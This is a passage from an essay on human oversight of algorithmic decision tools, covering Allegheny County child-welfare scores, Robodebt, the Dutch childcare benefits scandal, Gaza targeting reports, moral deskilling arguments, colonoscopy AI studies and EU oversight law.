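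For more than a year, the program misread some of those records and displayed scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores the program should have displayed and compared them with what workers did. It analyzed 11,802 referrals from before and after the program's introduction, leaving out cases that the law required workers to investigate.

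The workers took the program into account. After its introduction, their choices became more closely aligned with the risk scores, though they still investigated about 45 percent of cases, probably because the county had no capacity for more. Among cases that the corrected program would have marked as mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

When the displayed score was too low, workers often investigated anyway. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. After visiting the families, social workers offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and in 15 percent of the rest. The hotline workers had evidently noticed real signs of risk in the call or the records.

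Workers corrected scores that were too high less often than scores that were too low. They investigated 66 percent of all cases that the screen labeled mandatory and 57 percent of those it labeled mandatory by mistake, so they showed some resistance to the wrong labels but still investigated most of those families. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers adjusted for overestimates. Workers were better at noticing children the program had missed than at sparing families it had wrongly flagged. This could be a sensible priority, since a missed case of abuse can be fatal, or it could result from fear of being blamed for one.

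The "correct" score was also only what the program would have calculated from the right data, and it could be wrong about a family. Many of the errors were small. But the comparison tests attention better than most laboratory studies do, because the workers could consult other evidence. The researchers think it helped that workers kept full access to the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed.

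Later interviews suggest what information the workers were using. Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed hotline staff in the same county for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. Workers drew on details of the family's situation that the program didn't have, including what the caller had alleged. They also knew that it predicted long-term events, while they were worried about whether a child was safe now. But some felt pressure from the organization to agree with it. In a related study that year, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated that following the program alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. Human discretion therefore reduced a racial disparity here, although it seems to have increased one among Kentucky's judges.

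### How Australia stopped checking with employers

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an agency removed the workers who would have noticed its errors. The scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits because they under-reported their income. Between 2015 and 2019 it wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023).

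The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. This involved no machine learning. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost his job, and reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging gives him A$1,000 in every fortnight, so he appears to have hidden A$13,000, even though his reports and the tax office's figure are both correct.

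Before the scheme, a department officer who saw such a mismatch would ask the employer when the person had earned the money, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*. In the example, the employer's answer would have cleared the man. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) confirms that a person was involved in every investigation then. Officers checked only about 20,000 files a year, so most mismatches, including many real overpayments, went unexamined.

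Under Robodebt, the department instead asked people to explain the mismatch on a website. If they didn't answer, or left gaps, the system filled in the averaged income and could calculate a debt. Some people had moved and may never have received the letter, and others couldn't make sense of the questions. The Parliament of Australia's *Communicating with Centrelink* opens with a public servant telling a Senate committee about working through the form with her daughter. She found some questions nonsensical and said people were guessing just to finish the form.

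People had trouble reaching anyone who could help. The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system* quotes the Ombudsman's finding that the first letters left out the compliance helpline's number and that service center staff didn't always know how the system worked. If people still didn't respond, debt collectors could take over. Most of these steps no longer involved an official who could hear something from the person and change the decision as a result.

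Some staff did notice. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the Royal Commission into the scheme that she had warned senior people in the department that it was raising debts people didn't owe. She saw the moral problem, but her warnings didn't change the system. Information also failed to get through at higher levels. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging or the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the proposal, and that a second, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four others of corrupt conduct. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system complied with the law, and the scheme continued until late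 2019.

Wilson knew about the 2014 advice, so this case differs from one in which a caseworker's attention drifts while a score is on the screen. The National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the Ombudsman received the advice with a false explanation and without the instructions behind it, which would have shown the explanation was false. Better perception among senior officials might not have helped, since some of them already knew what was wrong.

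The software made the error easy to repeat and removed the step at which an officer would have called an employer. It didn't require either the averaging or the rule that people had to disprove their debts. Services Australia, as the department that ran the scheme is now called, begins its list of the scheme's versions with the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process", and a clerk with a calculator could have made the same error of dividing by 26. The computer could also have sent every mismatch to an officer, but that would have cost too much for a government that wanted to save billions of dollars.

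The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) seems to have believed that a loss of contact between officials and the public was a large part of the problem. It recommended more face-to-face help for vulnerable people, better ways for frontline staff to report problems, and that senior officials spend some time serving the public themselves.

### Dutch parents and the all-or-nothing rule

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud over childcare benefits, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021. A month earlier, a parliamentary committee had called the affair *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in a report. Unlike in the Australian case, the Dutch state used an algorithm that learned from past cases, but much of the harm came from other decisions.

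One was to investigate people in groups. When officials suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they could stop the benefits of all the parents who used it before establishing whether any particular parent had done anything wrong. The National Ombudsman examined one such operation in 2017 and found that it had affected 232 families. The authority had asked them for documents without making clear which ones were missing, and had left many of their objections unresolved for a long time. The parliamentary committee also described a working assumption that 80 percent of the people under investigation were guilty and 20 percent innocent, which would give an official who accepted it little reason to read any one parent's letter closely.

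Another was the law, or the way officials and courts read it. A parent who couldn't prove that she had paid her own small share of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit. For example, a parent who had received €10,000 and had no receipt for €500 owed the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019. Even a kind official who understood the family's situation would have had to explain why the rule didn't apply to them. Zacka's indifferent official hides behind supposedly inflexible rules, but here judges had confirmed that the rule was inflexible.

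The algorithm helped select which applications an official would check, but it was not the source of the rule that a missing receipt should cost a year's benefits. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the official was not told why an application had scored as high-risk. The algorithm also used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk indicator, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory. It therefore directed suspicion at certain people and gave the official nothing to check that suspicion against.

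Politicians and managers added pressure. After a case of organized benefit fraud caused outrage in 2013, parliament demanded a harder line, and the fraud teams were supposed to recover enough money to pay for themselves. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of the tax authority's own lawyers, advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors didn't follow the advice. A second parliamentary inquiry titled its 2024 report *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law") and described an institutional failure, blaming parliament, the government and the courts as well as officials. The inquiries had no means of determining whether the risk model made individual officials notice less about the parents.

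### Twenty seconds for a target in Gaza

The shortest human review in any of these settings appears in a disputed account of the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that a check of a sample had found it wrong in about one case in ten.

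One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. He described himself as a stamp of approval. In that time he could hardly have found evidence that the program was wrong. According to the officers, the military often struck these men at home at night, when their families were likely to be there.

The Israeli military denied this in a statement to *The Guardian*, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the conditions of international law. Both accounts could be partly true, since officers may spend only seconds on the independent examination that the rules require. No outside body has timed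 the reviews, and the 20-second figure comes from what officers told journalists.

Even by the officers' account, people made the most important choices. Commanders decided to include junior fighters, to strike them at home, and to accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each one. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on October 7, 2023, had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, and the military acknowledged that its rules had changed. Officers also told Abraham that superiors kept pressing them for more targets. A program that produces thousands of names makes it possible to meet that demand, and a strict limit on civilian deaths would have restrained it.

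In April 2025, *The New York Times* reported that the Israeli military had used other AI tools to analyze intercepted calls and find the approximate location of a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari. The strike that killed him in October 2023 also killed more than 125 civilians, according to the monitoring group Airwars. The report is more relevant to how the military finds people than to how long anyone spends considering who else is in the building.

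One officer told the journalists that he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a grieving soldier, because everyone around him had lost people on October 7. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." He may have meant that the machine was less vengeful than his colleagues, which is close to Bloom's case against empathy. He may also have meant that it relieved him of a burden, as in the experiments on delegation. The remark is one man's testimony and is consistent with both readings.

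### Working conditions compared

The table compares the conditions under which people worked. The last row follows the officers' account, which the Israeli military disputes.

| Setting | Freedom to reject the output | Time for a case | Contact with the affected person | Who bears the cost of a wrongly harsh decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail in Kentucky | Full, for a brief reason | A few minutes | None; a court employee had interviewed the defendant | The defendant, in jail |
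| Child welfare in Allegheny County | Full, but closing a "mandatory" case needed a supervisor | Enough to consult the records | The worker heard the caller, and an investigator might visit | The family, through an investigation |
| Robodebt | Often no official decided | Often none | Letters and a website | The recipient, who had to disprove the debt |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Limited by the all-or-nothing rule | Varied; officials stopped some payments for whole groups | Mostly letters and documents | The parents, who could owe a year's benefits |
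| Targeting in Gaza | Formally full | About 20 seconds | None | The person targeted, with family and neighbors |

The clearest case of people correcting an algorithm is in Allegheny County, where hotline workers had other evidence, time to read it and permission to act on it. The comparison can't show which of these mattered most, because the settings differ in so many other ways. For example, hotline workers expect to hear about frightened children, while targeting officers are at war. Personal contact may also matter less than the distance theories suggest. The hotline workers usually hadn't met the families, but information about them from sources other than the score still helped.

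Software can change these conditions before it changes how staff think. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) observes that organizations often expect staff to decide faster once they have decision support, while holding them just as responsible as before and giving them little say over the system. A caseworker who now has three minutes for a forty-page file may miss the hospital letter because she is short of time. If her office let her keep the time the program saves, she might notice more than she did without it.

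In every row of the table, a wrongly harsh decision harms someone other than the decision maker, who may never find out about the mistake. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) points out that when a released defendant commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done. McKay mentions Keith White, who spent 83 days in a Kentucky jail awaiting trial because he couldn't pay bail of $7,500. Jailing him couldn't show the judge whether he would have come to court if released. In child welfare, an investigator who visits a wrongly flagged family can at least discover that the children are fine, and the hotline can learn from the mistake. Under Robodebt, nobody made such a visit. When a recipient gave up and paid a false debt, the department recorded the money as recovered, as it would have for a real debt.

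## Loss of moral skill over years of use

The hotline workers in Allegheny County had learned to judge calls before the county introduced risk scores, which may be why they often noticed when a score was too low. Workers hired since 2016 have learned the job with the scores. Some of them may never have developed their predecessors' ability to recognize when a child is in danger, and switching the program off wouldn't teach it to them.

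Shannon Vallor's thesis of moral deskilling concerns lasting harm of this kind. She worried that people who sincerely want to do right might lose the ability to tell what a situation requires of them. She made this argument about soldiers in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) and extended it to new media and social robots in 2015.

### Vallor's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

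1. People acquire moral skill through repeated practice, with good models to imitate and feedback on their mistakes.
2. When a machine takes over a kind of decision, the people who used to make it lose that practice.
3. Practical wisdom, and therefore good character, requires moral skill.
4. So people who hand over enough of their moral decisions may end up with worse characters.

The claim about practice comes from Aristotle. A child learns honesty by telling the truth, at first copying someone honest. With time she also learns whom to tell, when, how and how much, which no rule could have taught her. The philosopher Julia Annas (2023) likewise compares acquiring a virtue to learning a practical skill. Vallor infers that officers can't become morally expert by studying textbooks on just war, and she doubts that simulators are rich or serious enough to replace experience.

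Vallor's argument is somewhat weaker for a benefits office, because moral skill needs feedback to develop and caseworkers may get none, with or without software. A caseworker may have been repeating the same mistakes for years, so a program that takes over her decisions may deprive her of less than Vallor suggests.

Vallor expects automation to remove practice even where a human keeps a veto. Some weapon systems give their operator a fraction of a second to use it, and one operator may have to supervise dozens or hundreds of drones. She thinks such supervisors might have less discretion than air traffic controllers. She also questions how they would become qualified, since a person normally needs experience of making similar decisions to overrule someone else's competently, and nobody gets that experience in a fully automated unit. An office could therefore lose good oversight as its experienced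 caseworkers retired.

Practical wisdom, in Aristotle's sense, is the ability to perceive what a particular situation demands and adapt to it. Vallor considers moral skill necessary for practical wisdom but not sufficient for virtue. A caseworker could be very good at spotting hardship and do nothing about it, or help only when her manager is watching. Some philosophers think this shows that virtues are not skills, since a skill is only a capacity to act well and a virtue includes wanting to. *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue* (Stichter, 2015) argues that this difference disappears once we consider the performer instead of the performance. A pianist can play a piece badly on purpose and still have the skill, but we expect a dedicated pianist to care about playing well. Vallor's argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody can reliably act well without moral skill.

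She would regret the loss of moral skill even if machines made better decisions than people. Many people would be sorry if nobody could make furniture by hand any more, however good the factory-made chairs were, and she thinks moral skill is worth far more than carpentry. But a mother whose payments are at stake might prefer a program that is right more often to a wise caseworker who is right less often. Unqualified supervisors should concern the mother more than the loss itself, because they may be unable to correct the program when it is wrong about her.

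Vallor says that whether a given technology causes moral deskilling in a given setting is an empirical question. She points out that even without software, armies can discourage moral judgment with legalistic templates and decision trees. She also recalls that in the 1920s people feared the telephone would ruin human relationships.

### Technology that builds moral skill

Computers made some of office workers' old skills redundant but also taught them new ones, and Vallor thinks the same could happen with moral skills. Software could point out morally important features of a battlefield to soldiers, or show them how well their pattern of decisions fits their ideals of courage and restraint. She would limit automation to situations where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, so that people still get enough practice in other situations.

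A benefits office could use a program to give caseworkers feedback they have always lacked. After six months, it could show each caseworker which of the families whose benefits she suspended turned out to be innocent, and how the suspension affected them. She might learn more about hardship from one year of this feedback than from ten years of working with paper files.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling* (2019), Brian Patrick Green of Santa Clara University suggests that AI could train people's moral attention by filtering out distractions and highlighting ethical issues. He adds that it must not make the decisions for them, or they will come to depend on it. But highlighting can create dependence too. If a program always marks hospital letters in a case file, a caseworker no longer has to look for them, and she may overlook one that the program fails to mark.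 To build her skill, the program would have to let her search first and then show her what she had missed.

### Whether delegation frees people for harder cases

Delegating easy decisions could leave people more time and energy for difficult ones. Green compares this to airlines using autopilot for the uneventful parts of a flight and leaving takeoff and landing to the pilots, who therefore keep the skills that matter most. He also hopes that AI might solve enough of life's easier problems for people to concentrate on hunger and war. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) proposes another reason, that practical judgment may be treated as a finite resource. A caseworker who has considered thirty routine claims by lunchtime may have little left for a family whose claim is difficult.

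However, the time saved may not go to the hard cases. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) questions the hope that AI will let doctors spend more time with their patients. Demand for healthcare is nearly unlimited, and hospitals can count patients more easily than they can measure care, so Sparrow and Hatherley expect hospitals to use the savings to treat more people. Doctors may also have to check whatever the AI flags as relevant, which could mean reading more data than before.

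Green's comparison has another weakness. A pilot knows in advance when the landing will come, but a caseworker can't tell which claims are difficult until somebody has looked at them. The mother's claim looks like an ordinary payroll mismatch to anyone who hasn't read the letter. Sorting easy cases from hard ones is a large part of moral perception. If the program does the sorting, it determines which families get a caseworker's attention, and it will miss those whose difficulties aren't in its data.

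Easy cases may also be how beginners learn. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) argues that people develop abilities by attempting, failing and revising, so a tool that does this for learners can stop them from developing the skill. Richardson and colleagues cite research in which students with unrestricted access to a generative AI tool did better than their peers while using it and worse without it. An abstract for a lecture on PhilTechTalks suggests that automating repetitive tasks may do no harm unless it removes the conditions people need to develop a capacity. A new caseworker's first two hundred routine claims are repetitive, but they may teach her what an ordinary file looks like and so help her recognize an unusual one.

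Delegating routine work to software seems safer for experienced staff than for trainees. An office could have new caseworkers decide claims without the software for their first year or two, though the office would then lose much of the saving that justified it.

### Individuals or institutions

In *Tools of war and virtue* (2023), Sigurd Hovd of the Peace Research Institute Oslo accepts that technology can cause moral deskilling but disagrees with Vallor about where it occurs. He says her argument treats military virtue as a distinct kind of virtue that people can acquire only in war. He quotes her 2015 article, which denies that soldiers can learn such virtues in a classroom or a simulator. If military courage is just one form of courage, an ordinarily decent person who becomes a drone supervisor already has most of what she needs. She only has to learn how to apply her existing character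 to a new situation.

Hovd adds that most soldiers see too little combat to develop a virtue from it. And if only people with experience of war could judge it morally, elected politicians would have no standing to oversee an army.

Both philosophers discuss Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot. On March 16, 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in and around the Vietnamese hamlet of My Lai. Thompson realized what was happening and landed between the troops and the fleeing villagers. Vallor presents this as a perfect example of military virtue. Hovd asks whether Thompson learned this virtue in war, since he grew up in Georgia in a disciplined family that denounced racism, and had been a Boy Scout and active in his church. But Hovd does not compare Thompson's upbringing with that of the soldiers who killed the villagers, some of whom may also have been scouts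 and churchgoers.

Hovd's reading of Vallor is also somewhat uncharitable. In 2013 Vallor wrote that people need compassion and courage in both civilian life and battle, though these virtues call for different conduct in each. She can accept that Thompson brought his decency with him to the war and still say that he needed experience to recognize a massacre from the air. Hovd concedes that a decent person needs "situational awareness" in an unfamiliar role. A caseworker's situational awareness includes knowing what a hospital letter implies about a payroll mismatch, and she could lose that awareness without becoming a worse person in general.

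Hovd's own theory is that skills depend on surroundings, so people can become less capable when their surroundings change. In 1951 the National Basketball Association widened the lane in front of the basket from 6 to 12 feet, which curbed the advantage of very tall players like George Mikan. Mikan could still do everything he had done before, but it was less useful. Hovd thinks new weapons change armies in a similar way. Drones made air strikes cheaper, so the United States carried out more of them. The State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, defended the strikes on the grounds that nothing about the technology itself was unlawful and that the country had long used air strikes against enemy leaders. In Hovd's view, this defense failed to consider what it is like for civilians to live under armed aircraft that never leave. The institution could miss this even if no individual operator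 became callous. Hovd expects the most serious deskilling among military leaders, who are responsible for the whole campaign.

Robodebt fits his account well. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who warned her superiors about false debts, had evidently kept her moral perception, but the department had no effective way to use it. The Dutch lawyer Sandra Palmen was in a similar position. Neither case shows that other staff had kept theirs.

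Hovd also thinks that moving ethical knowledge from professionals into technology and procedures is mostly harmless, as long as the institution keeps that knowledge. A benefits office could, for example, program its system never to suspend a family's benefits while a child is in the hospital. Such rules would work for hardships somebody has already thought of, but Wood and Rebera argue that people also respond to morally important details that nobody can write down as rules in advance. An office that relied entirely on its rules would still need someone to notice when a family's situation didn't fit them.

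If a caseworker used the fraud program for ten years and then moved to an office that still uses paper, Vallor would expect her to go on missing hospital letters, because her own skill had weakened. Hovd would expect her to soon do as well as her new colleagues, because the old office had been the problem.

### Practice outside work

It is doubtful that using a program at work could weaken a caseworker's moral perception in the way that disuse weakens a technical skill. Unlike a pilot, who can't practice landing at home, a caseworker uses her skill all day, such as when she notices that her son has gone quiet at breakfast or that a neighbor is struggling on the stairs.

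The indifferent welfare officials Zacka describes presumably had families and friends, which gives some reason to doubt that ordinary life is enough to maintain moral skill. But Zacka attributes their indifference to the daily pressures of the job rather than a lack of practice, and an official who is indifferent at work may be perceptive everywhere else.

The objection is also stronger against the claim that people lose a skill than against the claim that they never acquire it. Green's examples of lost skills include farming and hunting, but most people in rich countries who can't run a farm never learned how. Likewise, a caseworker who trained on paper may keep her ability to notice hardship throughout her career, while one who has always had the flag may never develop it, even if she notices a lot about her neighbors. Research on experienced staff would miss this failure to develop the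 skill.

People may also get less moral practice outside work. If they use machines to look after elderly parents, settle quarrels and answer friends' messages too, they will have fewer occasions to notice what someone else needs. In 2015, Vallor extended her argument to new media and social robots, which makes it harder to object that people still get practice in the rest of their lives.

### Doctors whose AI was switched off

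The nearest thing to a direct test comes from colonoscopy, although the skill involved is visual. The doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots live on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have a higher rate are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

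*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centers introduced AI in late 2021. After the introduction, doctors used AI for some colonoscopies and not for others, depending on the date. The figures below come from a summary by Margaret Zhou of Stanford University, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025).

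| Colonoscopies without AI | Before the centers introduced AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancer found | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .009). The other differences were not statistically significant. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, so they may have mainly missed smaller or less dangerous growths.

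The study was observational and had no comparison center that went without AI throughout the period. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists a general trend over time, a change in the kind of patients, and the season as other possible explanations. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI after its introduction were chosen at random. If patients at higher risk tended to get the AI, doctors would have found fewer adenomas in the rest even if their skill had not declined. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find.

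Men made up 45 percent of the patients after the introduction, compared with 38 percent before. Men were more likely to have a detected adenoma, so this change should have raised the detection rate, which makes the result more convincing. With adjustment for sex, age and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 percent lower after the introduction.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may have picked up a new habit of searching less thoroughly rather than lost a skill. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience and more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they continued to perform some without AI. Three months of partial disuse seems too short to undo that much training. Zhou mentions a separate study in which doctors' eyes traveled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when AI was marking the polyps. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology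 News that the decline "points to a genuine change in behavior", which fits a habit at least as well as a lost ability. They also said the decline affected most of the doctors, but Zhou notes there were too few colonoscopies to analyze each doctor separately. The study did not test whether detection recovered once doctors had worked without AI for a while.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) avoids some of these problems. A single center installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms from January 2021 to December 2023. Doctors worked with and without AI in the same months, so the season can't explain a difference between the rooms. But the researchers left out examinations by novices, who might be the most likely to miss out on learning.

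*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial, includes doctors with different levels of experience. It measures how often they find at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, which Norway's national registry uses as a substitute for the adenoma detection rate. The measure will not detect a loss of skill if doctors who are used to AI overlook only polyps smaller than this.

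### Polyps and people in need

A polyp is much simpler to look for than a family's hardship. Doctors agree on what an adenoma is, and a laboratory can confirm that they have found one. There is no such test for whether the hospital letter was the most important page in the file, and the next family's trouble may look completely different. Caseworkers also get everyday practice in noticing other people's needs, while doctors look for polyps only at work.

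The tools also differ in that the colonoscopy AI searches for what the doctor is searching for, so she can leave some of the looking to it, while a fraud program doesn't look for hardship such as a sick child. If the colonoscopy result carried over directly to the benefits office, caseworkers would become worse at detecting fraud without the program. They would become worse at detecting hardship only if the program made them read files less closely in general, or trained them to treat everything except fraud risk as irrelevant. Either could happen, but the Polish study is not evidence for it.

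The study is relevant to how thoroughly people search. A doctor examining the bowel and a caseworker looking through forty pages can both miss something by stopping too soon, and relying on a machine may encourage this. To notice a letter, the caseworker has to come across it and also understand what it means for the family.

### A literature made mostly of arguments

In a survey of American health workers reported by Scientific American, 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Yet *Augmentation or erosion* identified only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after having used it. *AI in medicine* (2026), a review of deskilling among physicians, includes ethics among the affected skills, and *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) proposes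 a research agenda for healthcare and other fields.

There is even less evidence on moral skill. Vallor, Green and Hovd argue from philosophy, history and examples, and none of them measured anyone's moral skill before and after automation. Thirteen years after Vallor's first article, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (Güneysu, 2026) makes much the same argument, calling moral deskilling "a tangible threat" because soldiers acquire many of their virtues through repetition on the job. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, questions whether deskilling is the right concept for analyzing autonomous weapons. *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a project plan at the Australian National University, treats the effect of "moral automation" on moral skill as an open question and proposes to study it with philosophy,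 social psychology and computer science.

The scoping review of the wider field by Žnidarič and colleagues covers 937 papers, of which 353 (38 percent) are not empirical. Its few empirical papers on AI focus on abilities such as critical thinking and creativity, almost always in adults or university students, and rarely cite earlier findings on smartphones or multitasking. The review therefore contains very little evidence on whether a caseworker will still notice a sick child after using a fraud program for five years.

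Research on older technologies includes a much larger share of experiments and long-term studies, and its results are mixed. In some long-term studies, adolescents who often used several media at once reported growing attention problems. But Žnidarič and colleagues also cite reviews that found that the overall effect of digital media on cognitive performance is often trivial and that fears of widespread "digital dementia" are vastly overstated. Moral deskilling could likewise be real but small.

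### A study that could test the thesis

An agency with many benefits offices could test Vallor's thesis when it introduces a fraud-detection program. It would give offices the program in random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting. If every office had the program within six months, researchers could measure only six months of effects, so the rollout would have to be slow, perhaps taking four or five years.

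Every caseworker would decide a few invented claims with the program switched off, before the first office receives the program and twice a year after that. Each claim would contain a hidden, morally important fact, such as the hospital letter. A panel that included people who had lived on benefits would decide beforehand which facts a good caseworker should notice. Caseworkers would know that some of their claims were tests, but not which ones, and no real family would be at risk. The researchers would record whether a caseworker opened the page containing the fact, whether she mentioned the fact when explaining her decision, and what she decided.

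The effect of the program is then

(change in offices with the program) − (change in offices still waiting)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that caseworkers in both groups notice the hidden fact 60 percent of the time at the start. Two years later, the figure is 45 percent in offices with the program and 55 percent in those still waiting for it, perhaps because everyone's workload has grown. The program's effect is (−15) − (−5), or a loss of 10 percentage points. The Polish researchers could not do this subtraction because none of their centers were still waiting.

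A study like this would need about 390 caseworkers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 50 percent, with one test claim per person. Caseworkers in the same office share a manager and habits, so the necessary number could easily be twice as high.

Some claims should also contain hidden facts that have no moral importance, such as a wrong date on a payslip. Others should come from unfamiliar settings, such as a story about a neighbor. Some offices could stop using the program for two months near the end. These additions would help distinguish between several explanations.

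| Result with the program switched off | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers miss wrong dates as often as signs of hardship | They read less carefully in general |
| They miss signs of hardship but still catch wrong dates | Their moral perception at work has weakened |
| They miss hardship in benefits claims but notice it in the story about a neighbor | The loss is limited to their job |
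| They recover within the two months | They had acquired a habit, and their skill is intact |
| Only those trained with the program do badly | They never acquired the skill |
| They do well on the tests, but their office treats real families more harshly | The institution has changed more than its staff, as Hovd expects |

Caseworkers who dislike the program may resign, and if they are also the most perceptive, the average skill in their offices will fall even though no individual has lost any. The researchers should follow the same people over time and record who leaves. They should also give caseworkers as much time for a test claim as for a real one, since someone who has twenty minutes for a test and three for a real file may notice more in the test than she would at work.

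The tests could also prevent the loss they are meant to measure, because caseworkers who know that a file may contain a hidden letter have a reason to keep looking for one. The researchers could check this by testing some caseworkers twice a year and others only at the end. If those tested regularly notice more, the agency can use the tests as a cheap way to give its staff practice.

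## What human oversight needs from the overseer

Laws often allow an office to use a risky program only if a person oversees it. In the European Union, a benefits office with a fraud-detection program has to consider two such laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act.

### What European law requires

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person has the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects her legally or in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). This right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when she has explicitly consented, or when a law authorizes it. In the first two cases, she can still at least demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. In the third, which is the most likely for a benefits office,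 the law must contain suitable safeguards.

If a caseworker makes the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR mostly doesn't apply. This gives an office a reason to hire someone to approve whatever the program recommends. European data protection authorities have said that such token approval does not count as human involvement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organization that receives the score relies heavily on it.

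The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported that a draft under discussion among national governments appeared to have dropped the change. The governments agreed on their position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but any change to the GDPR also needs the European Parliament's agreement.

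Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems even when a human makes the final decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help public authorities grant, reduce or revoke benefits, so the fraud program would probably qualify. (A system like Robodebt, which only divided by 26, might not count as AI at all.) Its maker has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an overseer must be able to

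- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an office that uses a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell the people affected that it is using the system.

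All five abilities in Article 14 concern the program. A caseworker could have them all without opening the hospital letter. The article's stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which arguably requires her to know something about the family, but it doesn't state this explicitly. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticized the draft for placing little emphasis on overseers' own responsibilities.

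These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. The fraud program is a stand-alone system.

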